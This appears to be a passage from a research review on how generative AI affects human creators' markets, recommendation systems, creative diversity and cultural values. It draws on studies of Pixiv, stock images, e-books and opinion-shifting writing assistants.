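Their data support this conclusion only weakly. They explain the power law with a model in which each new view goes to a random creator with probability r, and otherwise to creators in proportion to their existing popularity. This gives α = 1 + 1/(1 − r), which is never below 2. But α was below 2 on YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook in 2024, so the model can't account for the four platforms with the greatest inequality.

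The study by Strauss and colleagues is good evidence that a few creators take most of the money online, but not that recommendation software is the reason. They never observed the algorithms, and they had to estimate earnings for creators who kept them private, often the most successful ones. The mix of creators also changed, as the share on Twitter who made adult content rose from 46% to 58% between 2021 and 2024. Earnings followed a power law (α = 2.24) even among creators with no social media account.

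Strauss and colleagues expect that a surge in AI content will make people rely even more on platforms' algorithms to find anything. They argue that AI may make it easier to become a creator, but that it won't make creators' incomes more equal unless the algorithms change.

### How unpopular AI songs crowd out new human ones

A service can only find out whether people like a new song by recommending it to some of them. Each of these trial exposures takes the place of a song the listener was more likely to enjoy, so the service has good reason to limit them.

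Suppose a service allows 18 million trial exposures a day and divides them equally among new tracks. If people upload 90,000 human tracks in a day, each gets 200 exposures. Adding 90,000 AI tracks cuts each human track's share to 100, even if nobody plays an AI track a second time.

Fewer trials also make it harder to pick out the best songs. Suppose 10% of listeners save a very good song and 5% save an ordinary one, and the service promotes every song that at least 8% of its trial listeners save. With 200 trials, a very good song has an 86% chance of promotion and an ordinary one has a 4% chance. With 100 trials, those chances become 79% and 13%.

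If one human song in 100 is very good and all the AI songs are ordinary, the service used to promote about 4,700 songs a day, of which 16% were very good. It now promotes about 23,600, of which 3% are very good. All the promoted songs compete for the next round of attention. The service could raise its threshold for promotion, but would also reject more of the very good songs.

Individual uploaders also benefit from volume. Someone who uploads 1,000 ordinary AI tracks gets 100,000 trial exposures and can expect about 128 promotions, while a songwriter with one very good single gets 100 exposures and has a one in five chance of not being promoted. Islam notes a similar problem on social media, where people who post very often can dominate other users' feeds.

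A better system would stop testing bad songs early. If it dropped each AI track after 20 people had skipped it, the AI tracks would use only 1.8 million exposures, and each human track would still get 180. This helps only if the AI songs are clearly bad. The lost exposure mainly hurts newcomers, because established musicians have followers who play their new songs without any recommendation.

### Do AI systems prefer AI-written text?

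Recommendation software that analyses the works themselves may treat human and AI works differently, unlike software that only counts plays. In an experiment published in 2025 by Laurito, Kulveit and colleagues, five language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by an AI model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36% of the time. Across all the AI writers, the models chose AI text in about 78% of comparisons for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films.

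Żatuchin reanalysed the original data to test whether models particularly favour their own writing. The models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preference for AI text would predict, but the margin of error runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so there may be no such effect. The models seem to share a preference for AI text. If so, an author who adopts a style that one company's model favours can use the same style for the others.

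The order of the descriptions also mattered a great deal. In the runs that recorded it, order alone typically decided about 40% of the items. Because the models were given each pair in both orders, this pulled the results towards 50% and probably hid some of their preference for AI text. It is harder to rule out that the AI descriptions were clearer or more persuasive, although for products the human judges mostly preferred the human ones. Żatuchin's paper reanalyses old choices, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest.

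Search engines have a similar problem. According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), Dai and colleagues introduced the term "source bias" after finding that search models ranked AI passages above human ones with the same meaning. Later researchers found a similar preference for AI-generated images and videos. However, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that keyword search sometimes favours AI text and sometimes human text.

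*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 search models on 14 collections of paired human and AI passages. Five of the models had learned from passages that people had marked as relevant to a query. All five favoured AI text in every collection, and 61 of the 70 results were statistically significant. Across these 70 results, the AI passages' share of the top five places, weighted by rank, ranged from slightly over 50% to 67%. The other eight models gave mixed results, and some strongly favoured human text.

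The researchers then trained three of those eight on relevance examples too. One had given human passages 64% of the weighted top places on a standard collection, but after this training its preference almost disappeared. Another went from favouring human text to slightly favouring AI text. This is strong evidence that the training causes much of the bias.

Huang and colleagues think the models learn to favor text that is more predictable and uses more specific words, because relevant passages in the training data tend to have these features. AI text tends to have them too, whether or not it is relevant. The preference remained after the researchers made the AI passages longer, so length does not explain it. But predictability and word choice, as the researchers measured them, had only a tiny correlation with the models' scores, so other features must also matter. Two changes to the models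 reduced the bias, which suggests that search companies could correct it.

An authorship label can reverse this preference. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) asked 556 people and 13 AI models to judge passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4. Some saw correct labels, some false labels and some none. Labels shifted preferences towards the text labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among AI models. A service that uses AI to choose works could therefore favour AI text when it is unlabelled and penalise it when it is labelled as AI.

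Companies already use language models to choose what people see. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2025 X was using its Grok model to rank posts in both of its main feeds. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to pick the best ten posts from a random hundred, and repeated this 5,400 times with different instructions and posts from three platforms. The models favoured polarising posts under almost all instructions and favoured posts with longer words on all three platforms. The instructions also made a large difference, with models picking more toxic posts when asked for engaging ones and avoiding toxic posts when asked for informative ones.

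A preference for formal language could well favour AI writing, though Pagan and colleagues did not compare human and AI posts. The models they tested were given only the text, without likes or follower counts. A recommender like this would depend less on past popularity, which would help unknown human writers and anyone who can generate thousands of posts in the style it ranks highly.

### When recommendation holds AI works back

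A recommender that learns from skips will soon stop recommending AI songs that people dislike, but many listeners in blind tests enjoyed AI songs and would have little reason to skip them. People also rarely skip background music, so if a service rewards uninterrupted listening, a bland AI track may do better than a human song that is harder to ignore.

Signals such as saves and shares probably favour human artists more. In Edelblum and Poe's research, people who enjoyed a song they knew was by AI were 15–25% less willing to endorse it. If each group of listeners to a human song attracted a new group of the same size, and each group of listeners to an AI song attracted one 15–25% smaller, the AI song's newest group would be 6–20% of the size of the human song's after ten rounds. This assumes that people share songs as they say they will and know which ones come from AI.

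A service would also have reason to limit AI music if subscribers who heard a lot of it were more likely to cancel. But a recommender that learns from clicks may never detect this link, because a cancellation can come months after the songs that caused it. De Pasquale and colleagues note that researchers are trying to build recommenders that improve long-term satisfaction, but that scarce data and delayed feedback make this difficult.

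A service can also deliberately exclude AI works from its recommendations, as Deezer does with the AI tracks it detects. It then gives those tracks no trial exposures, which leaves more for human newcomers.

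## What human creators did when AI works entered their markets

Human creators who face competition from AI can leave the market, produce less, move to other subjects or start using AI themselves. These responses have very different consequences but often can't be told apart in the data. For example, a count of artists who sell human-made pictures falls by one whether an illustrator switches to AI or gives up art.

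### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese website where people post art in the style of anime and manga. In October 2022 the writing service NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. The generator could not keep a character looking the same from one image to the next, which matters much more in a comic than in a single picture.

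In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used this difference to estimate the generator's effect, comparing about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists who had all posted before the launch. The two groups' uploads had followed similar trends before the launch. In the six months after it, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, or by 11.3% excluding AI posts.

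Fewer than 0.5% of these illustrators posted mainly AI pictures after the launch, although others may have used AI for sketches without saying so. Almost 90% of the AI pictures came from people who had joined since the launch. These newcomers posted about 15 times a month, while established illustrators posted 1.6 times.

The most productive 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, and the less productive half increased theirs by about 7%. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches or details. They also report a larger fall among illustrators who usually linked to sites where they sold their work (14.3%) than among the rest (9.4%), but this is weak evidence that professionals cut back more than hobbyists. The study compares these commercial illustrators with commercial comic artists, and the measured fall is larger only because those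 comic artists posted a good deal more than before. The estimates imply that commercial illustrators' own uploads held up about 6% better than those of other illustrators.

Illustrators also lost attention, which they depend on to sell subscriptions and commissions. Bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30% relative to comics, even though Pixiv had introduced some protection within weeks of the launch. According to *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), the site required labels on AI pictures, let users hide them and ranked them separately.

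The 10.1% figure mostly leaves out people who quit. Kim and colleagues counted each artist's uploads only between the artist's first and last months of posting. Someone who stopped for good in October 2022 therefore drops out of the data from then on instead of being counted as uploading nothing. The figure shows that illustrators who stayed produced less, and the total loss would be larger if more illustrators than comic artists left.

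The study is also a poor guide to the effects of current models. Newer image generators are much better at keeping a character consistent, so comics have probably lost much of the protection they had in 2022.

### Competition or protest?

Illustrators might have posted less because AI pictures took their audience, because they were angry about AI, or because they feared that companies would train models on their work. To separate these causes, Kim and colleagues compared franchises, such as Pokémon and Naruto, whose characters fans like to draw. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. The ratio was highest for the video game *Genshin Impact* and almost zero for the manga series *Detective Conan*. If illustrators were only protesting, their uploads should have fallen by similar amounts in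 both.

Attention fell much more in franchises with more AI pictures. The estimates imply that a franchise with 50 new AI illustrations for every 100 earlier illustrations lost about 45% more of its bookmarks per post than a franchise with none. The corresponding difference in uploads was only about 7% and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. So there is strong evidence that AI pictures drew attention away from human ones, but much weaker evidence that this is why illustrators posted less. Franchises with many AI pictures also tend to have plenty of pictures to train on, so their artists may have had the most reason to withhold new work.

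Some illustrators shifted their subjects slightly. The 15% of illustrators whose usual franchises had the most AI pictures began to draw slightly more franchises per month, about one extra for every 17 illustrators. Illustrators who had relied most on tags popular with AI users, such as descriptions of hair or clothing, used these tags less. But an artist can drop a tag without changing the picture, so this may partly be a change in labelling.

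It is also hard to separate competition from protest in studies of other art sites. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found that digital artists on DeviantArt published 21% fewer works than craft artists after the site launched its own image generator in November 2022. DeviantArt had also made its members' art available for training by default, which gave artists another reason to stop posting. Kim and colleagues point out that Lin studied successful, long-standing members, and they found larger declines among the most productive artists on Pixiv too.

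*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* reports that creators became less active on the Chinese site Lofter after it launched an AI generator, and more active on another site, Graffiti Kingdom, after it banned AI art. The study attributes this to the attitude towards AI that each policy signalled. That is plausible, but a ban also removes competitors, so creators might have welcomed it for purely commercial reasons.

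### More stock images, fewer human sellers

Stock-image libraries sell pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 one of the largest announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them, and the policy took effect about six months later. Because of copyright concerns, the library still banned AI images from its "editorial" category, which includes pictures of real brands.

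*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) treats each of 1,841 search terms as a small market and compares ordinary terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks, for which AI images were not allowed. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) gives newer estimates of how allowing AI images changed the ordinary markets.

| Measure | All images | Images made without AI |
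|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

Buyers seem to have gained, since they had more images to choose from and bought more of them. The quality measure comes from a model that predicts how likely an image is to sell, based on sales before the policy. Goldberg infers from the 2% rise among non-AI images that the human artists who left had mostly been making weaker images.

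The number of artists selling non-AI images fell by about the same proportion as sales of those images, so average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. But the remaining artists were each making about 20% more images. They had probably also sold more than average beforehand, so a typical artist who stayed may still have lost sales.

The 29% fall includes artists who left, artists who switched entirely to AI and artists who moved to other subjects. Any who moved to brand pictures would also make the comparison group look healthier, which would exaggerate the effect of AI. However, Goldberg and Lam found broadly similar results when they gave more weight to brand pictures that were unlike the ordinary ones. Goldberg reports that human artists moved into niches, while AI images clustered around similar content.

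Artists also began to leave before the library accepted any AI images. In the first six months after the announcement, the number of new non-AI images fell by about 14% and the number of artists making them by about 16%. Competition from AI images on the library itself can't have caused this early decline. Some artists may have left because they expected lower sales, and others may have left in protest.

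The growth in total sales is less certain than the loss to human sellers. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how many times, so they assumed every sale happened in the month the image was published. When they spread the sales over later months, the estimated growth in total sales fell from about 48% to 13%, but the estimated loss of non-AI sales stayed at about a third.

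Sales of non-AI images also became more concentrated. Goldberg and Lam measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one seller has the whole market. The index for non-AI images rose by 539 points from an average of about 1,400, roughly the change from seven sellers with equal shares to five. The departing artists therefore included some with a substantial share of sales, even if most made weaker images.

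Human artists' output fell by about 17% in markets for pictures of people, compared with 23% in other markets. Pictures of people need a signed release from the person shown, which can be difficult to provide for an AI-generated face that might resemble someone real.

The data in the 2025 version end around the start of 2024, when artists were using tools such as Midjourney and DALL·E 3. Later generators make fewer visible mistakes, so human sellers would probably lose more today. The library also charges the same price for every image, so AI sellers could not undercut human ones. In a market where sellers set their own prices, human artists might have to accept lower prices as well as fewer sales.

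### More books, including by established authors

Human creators show much less sign of leaving the book market. Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 titles for *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. The detector found AI text in almost none of the books released before 2023, but in 30% of those from 2023 and more than half of those from 2025.

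Most of the AI books attracted few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel measured readership by the number of customer ratings, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. AI books had about 89% fewer ratings than human ones in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025. Much of this gap exists because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. When the same author used AI for one book and not for another, the AI book had about 35% fewer ratings in 2023, and this gap also shrank over time. The improvement doesn't seem to come from authors' growing experience with AI, so Reimers and Waldfogel attribute it to better models.

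Reimers and Waldfogel used a standard model of consumer choice to estimate that AI books slightly increased consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. The gain from new releases was 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. With other assumptions about how easily readers switch between books, the 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%. These estimates assume that human authors would have written the same books without AI.

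Reimers and Waldfogel tested whether established authors were writing less by following authors in eight subcategories who had published their first book between 2010 and 2022. After adjusting for the usual decline in output over a career, they found that these authors' releases were stable until mid-2023 and then rose. In a later revision, Reimers and Waldfogel add that the authors' output of books without AI stayed level, so the extra books came from using AI. About 10% of the books that returning authors released from 2023 to 2025 contained AI text.

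This is good evidence that total output by established authors did not collapse, but it does not show that few of them stopped writing. Reimers and Waldfogel counted books rather than authors, so the total could rise even if a tenth of the authors stopped writing and the others used AI to publish more. They also had no comparison group that AI could not affect, so they used earlier careers to infer what would have happened without AI.

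Authors can also keep writing while earning less. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* compared the first three months' revenue of self-published novels released in 2023 and 2025. Among novels with no AI text that sold at least one copy, average revenue fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, a group covering fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI books had spread latest and least in that group, which is consistent with AI books taking revenue from human authors in the other genres. But fantasy could have become more popular for other reasons, and a single genre group provides only a weak comparison.

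The two book studies are hard to reconcile fully, because Reimers and Waldfogel found that average readership of human books was roughly constant. But they covered every kind of e-book, while the other study covered genre fiction, where readers may switch more easily between similar books. Ratings also don't show what readers paid.

Adopting AI did not always make authors more productive. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* followed 824 author names after their first book with substantial AI text, and only 311 published more often than before. Among the 385 that released more AI books, 287 published more often. Many authors seem to have tried AI once and stopped, while a smaller group used it to publish much more.

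The book studies are the most useful for forecasting because they include recent models. In the genre-fiction sample, books with substantial AI text accounted for almost no sales in early 2023 and about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it leaves out older bestsellers, and the AI share of all genre-fiction sales must be lower. Even so, this growth and the shrinking gap in ratings suggest that estimates from 2023 understate how well AI books compete now.

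### Artists' pay, jobs and hours

Studies of a single website cannot show whether artists who lose sales there make them up elsewhere. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis used national data to study American artists' work as a whole. The data cover 2017 to 2024 and come from employers and household surveys, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026). The household surveys matter because many artists are self-employed.

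Makridis ranked artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that language models could do or help with, then compared more and less exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In a summary for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis reports that estimated effects on earnings were mostly close to zero and sometimes slightly positive. Some estimates suggested weaker employment growth in the more exposed occupations, but they varied with the method. Hours changed more clearly than earnings, perhaps because artists produced more drafts and experimented more. If they worked longer for the same annual income, their hourly pay fell.

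These results count against a sudden, general collapse in artists' earnings by 2024, but they are weaker evidence about particular groups. A ranking based on language models may understate the threat to illustrators and musicians, whose main competition comes from image and music generators. Average earnings can also hold up because the lowest-paid people have left the occupation. The data end before the models of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor basis for predictions.

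Averages can also hide serious losses for a minority. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* describes a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, published in January 2026. About 9.3% of respondents said AI had cost them between 10% and 50% of their income over the past year, and another 2.7% had lost more than half. Some had lost contracts, and others said clients demanded lower fees and faster work.

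If the first group lost 30% on average and the second 75%, and everyone had started with the same income, total income would have fallen by only about 5%. A national study could easily miss a fall of that size, especially if some other artists were earning more. Survey respondents judged for themselves why they had lost income, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower than 12%.

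### Fewer beginners, fewer skilled creators later

AI could also reduce the number of skilled human creators without driving out those already working. Many people learn a creative trade partly through small, routine jobs, such as drawing icons, writing product descriptions or recording background music. These jobs pay beginners while they practice and bring feedback from clients, but they are also among the easiest to give to AI. If they disappear, fewer beginners can afford to continue, even if experienced creators have plenty of work.

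A fall in the number of people entering a creative profession would take a long time to reduce the number of skilled members. Suppose 1,000 people enter each year, spend five years learning and then work for another 25, so that there are 25,000 skilled members. If the number of entrants halves, the skilled group stays the same size for five years and then shrinks by 500 a year. Ten years after the change it is only 10% smaller, although it will eventually be half its original size. A study that follows experienced artists for six months, or even three years, could not detect this decline.

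The studies of Pixiv, stock images and Amazon include some data on newcomers, but none follows beginners to see whether they find paid work or become skilled. In the six months after NovelAI's launch, about 109,000 new illustrators on Pixiv posted mainly human work and 23,000 posted mainly AI pictures, but the AI group uploaded more in total, roughly 690,000 posts to 560,000. In the Amazon subcategories, more than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, about four times the share for returning authors. If many of the weaker artists who left the stock-image library were beginners, some of them might have become experts.

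Beginners don't always need paid work to learn. Only about 2% of established illustrators on Pixiv regularly linked to places where they sold their art, so most were probably practising without much hope of an income. AI can also give beginners instant feedback, or handle the parts of a project that would otherwise stop them finishing it. Losing paid work is most dangerous for skills that take years of full-time practice, such as orchestration or animation, because few people can keep that up as a hobby. If employers later wanted more human animators, they would have to wait years for new ones to train, and might well use AI in the meantime.

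## Whether losing market share means losing influence over values

If fewer people can make a living from songs, pictures and books, fewer people decide what those works are about. But people in general would lose influence over what they value only if AI pushed culture in a direction they did not choose. Otherwise, audiences might go on believing what they would have believed anyway. AI could push culture this way by offering a narrower range of ideas, changing how people speak and think, or supplying the training data for later models.

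### Do AI works narrow the range of ideas?

Much of the research on this follows an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, 2024). Some people wrote a short story alone, while others could first get either one idea or up to five from a language model. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative. But those stories were more similar to each other.

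Researchers usually measure how similar texts are by converting each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its content. They then compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional to each other and usually much lower for unrelated texts. On a scale where 100 means identical, the unaided stories averaged 90.0, and one AI idea raised this by 0.87. Almost all the stories scored close to 90, so this increase is larger than it sounds. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, put the effect at 0.56 standard deviations, which means the typical AI-assisted story resembled the rest of its group more closely than about 71% of unaided stories resembled theirs. They also found the effect with three other embedding models.

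Other studies have also found that people's ideas become more alike when they use AI. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pools earlier studies, found that AI help reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations, based on only six comparisons. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, describe a study in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. The unaided ideas were all different, but 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In another study, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, and only the group's ideas became more alike. Youngblood and colleagues infer that this happens because many people draw on the same model.

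If so, using several models might solve it, but *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on this. The study tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and describes 25 of the models in detail. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

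Those numbers are less striking than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Some of the answers from different models were hardly more alike than these. A real effect may remain, because the original study's pairs of answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody had measured how varied their answers to the same requests would be.

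*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to the group as each GPT-4 essay did.

Small changes in how people use AI can reduce or remove the effect. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with ideas from AI systems playing different characters. Among the 97 stories, those written with AI ideas were no more alike than those written without them, and the margins of error just exclude an effect as large as the original. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by asking models to write like a poet who avoids clichés. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

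In some experiments, AI has even increased diversity. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) showed some participants AI ideas alongside human ones before they added their own. People who saw only human ideas gradually converged, and the AI ideas counteracted this. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) found a similar effect when people and AI models repeatedly rewrote one another's stories. AI-only groups began with the most diverse stories but lost some of that diversity, while the stories from mixed groups grew steadily more diverse and ended up more diverse than those from AI-only or human-only groups.

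These results are compatible with Doshi and Hauser's. Writers who work separately have little reason to produce similar stories until they all consult one model. People who read one another's work already influence each other, and a model can bring in something new. Real musicians and novelists know one another's work, so experiments on isolated writers probably exaggerate the loss of diversity. But the mixed groups gained diversity only because people were still in them. If AI drives most people out of a market, the market will resemble the AI-only groups.

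Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Liu first reported that conservative discussion on two Reddit forums became more uniform after ChatGPT's release. Liu and Shu later reproduced 81% of this apparent change after replacing every comment with a random one of the same length, because the similarity measure mostly reflected comment length. An apparent convergence on technical question-and-answer sites also disappeared once they controlled for length. For visual art, *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) cites a study of an online platform where the average AI-assisted picture was less novel, but artists made so many more pictures that they contributed more novel work in total.

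None of these experiments measures values directly, and narrower output matters for values only if it changes what people think. Very different love songs could all take the same view of marriage, and people could listen to many similar songs without changing their own views of it.

### From a model's words to people's views

The clearest large-scale evidence that people pick up habits from AI concerns single words. Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" far more than people did. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words like this in 824,634 podcast episodes, keeping only unscripted conversation to exclude speakers reading AI text aloud. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they used other words that had followed the same trend before its release.

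In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, though the rise was clear for only 13. By the end of the study in April 2026, "delve" was about 15% less common than expected, probably because speakers had learned that it sounded like AI. Less notorious words such as "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed popular.

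Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can absorb a model's habits without noticing, but it tested word choice rather than values, and people copy one another's words in the same way.

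AI writing assistants can also shift users' opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues on 2,582 people. Biased suggestions moved views on issues such as standardised testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words, and warning people about the bias did not reduce it. About three quarters of users thought the suggestions were reasonable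 and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The researchers had deliberately biased these assistants, so the results show what a slanted assistant can do rather than what ordinary ones are doing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used ordinary models in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asking 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among those who let a model write much of the text. But people chose how much to use the model, and those without strong views may have relied on it most.

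Their second test avoids this problem. They gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students' changes were small and went in many directions, while the models' changes were larger and mostly went the same way. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model told to fix only the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

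Little is known about how long such effects last. The opinion experiments measured only short-term changes. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) has the longest follow-up of individuals. In it, 61 students did creative tasks over a week, some with ChatGPT and some without. Thirty days later, the ChatGPT users had lost their advantage in creativity, but their ideas were still more alike than the other students' ideas. That is a long time for an effect to last after a week of use, but the sample is too small to support much on its own.

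This evidence complicates the market argument, because people changed their words and opinions while talking or writing with an assistant, and this didn't depend on songwriters or novelists losing sales. In one of the Williams-Ceci experiments, reading a list of the AI's arguments had less effect than writing with its suggestions, so people who listen to AI songs may be affected less than people who draft emails with a chatbot. AI could therefore take over background music with almost no effect on people's beliefs.

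### What later models lose

AI works can also influence culture by becoming training data. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 songs, one of them in a rare style, generates 1,000 new songs, and the next model is trained only on those. Even if the first model produces each style in the right proportion on average, there is a 37% chance that none of its songs is in the rare style. The next model then has no examples of the style and cannot bring it back. If each new model is trained only on the previous model's songs, the chance that the style has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A style with 100 of the original 1,000 songs would almost certainly survive all ten rounds.

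This is the simplest form of what researchers call model collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simplified language model, that collapse is unavoidable when each model learns only from the output of earlier ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk, in which small errors accumulate, and finds that biased estimates, which have a systematic error, speed up the collapse.

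Human data can prevent model collapse. If half the songs in each round were new human ones, and one in 1,000 of those were still in the rare style, the style might be missing from some rounds, but human songs would bring it back every two or three rounds on average. Seddik and colleagues estimate how much AI data a mixture can contain before collapse becomes a risk. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that developers can also avoid collapse by adding AI data to the original human data instead of replacing it. This is more realistic than training only on AI output, since companies have little reason to delete their old data.

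Old recordings preserve a style as it was, but they cannot show how its musicians would have responded to later events. If the last few people working in a style gave up, later models could go on imitating it indefinitely, but it would stop changing in response to human lives. Research on model collapse does not measure this kind of loss.

The models people now use show little sign of general collapse, and they have become much more capable even as AI text has spread online. This is weaker evidence about rare styles, since a model can get better at mathematics while its stories become more alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI-generated training data may be one reason different models give similar answers, but they could not separate it from other causes, such as shared human data. Developers can correct a habit once they know about it. Yakura and colleagues found that, when editing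 text, OpenAI's later models used "delve" less often than people do. They also warn that human speech is no longer an independent source of data, because people have begun to talk like the models.

### If people still choose what they like

The main objection to the whole argument is that people still decide what to play, buy and read. If AI songs succeed because listeners enjoy them, culture is still responding to human taste, just as it did when people wrote the songs. Davidson makes a version of this objection in arguing that people with money will decide which culture to pay for. On this view, replacing human songwriters would affect their careers, but it would change public values no more than replacing human weavers changed what people like to wear.

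The reply is that people get their tastes partly from the culture around them. A simple model shows how this could let culture drift even if everyone always chooses freely. Suppose a listener's taste is a number x, such as how polished she likes songs to be. The service plays her songs that are slightly more polished than she would like, by an amount c, because AI models produce that style most easily. Each year her taste moves a fraction a of the way towards what she hears. It also moves a fraction h of the way back towards 0, the taste she would have without the service, because of friends, family, local musicians and her own temperament. The yearly change in her taste is

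ac − hx.

Let c be 1 and a be 0.2. With no pull back (h = 0), her taste moves 0.2 points a year, or 10 points in 50 years. Yet the songs are never more than one point away from what she wants at the time, so she has no reason to complain or switch services. With h = 0.05, her taste settles at ac/h, or 4 points from where it started. With h = 0.01, it eventually settles 20 points away.

The objection is therefore strong only when people have firm tastes of their own or many other influences on them. Acerbi and de Courson found that even weak preferences often determine where culture settles, which supports the objection. Competitive displacement would weaken those other influences if human musicians were a large part of them. For most people, family and friends probably matter more, and AI companions threaten their influence more than AI songs do.

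The nudge c also existed before AI. Record companies and radio stations have always promoted what was easy to make or sell, and culture has always shaped people's taste in music. But many people did the nudging, and they disagreed with one another and had grown up in the same culture as their listeners. With AI, a few companies' training methods could have the same effect on everyone, without anyone at those companies intending it.

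Youngblood and colleagues describe a drift towards a few common themes across 130,882 chains of images on Artbreeder, a site where people modify one another's AI images. The drift came both from the generator, which made some images easier to reach than others, and from users, who preferred to build on simple and familiar pictures even though more novel ones led to more popular results. Nobody forced the users to make these choices, but it is hard to argue that they wanted the culture that resulted.

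### Telling a welcome change from lost influence

Suppose that by 2040 people like calmer and simpler songs than they do now, and say they are happy with the change. Sales would look the same whether people had developed this taste themselves or software had led them to it. Satisfaction surveys would not distinguish the two cases either because, as Sahoo points out, people judge culture by preferences that culture itself has shaped.

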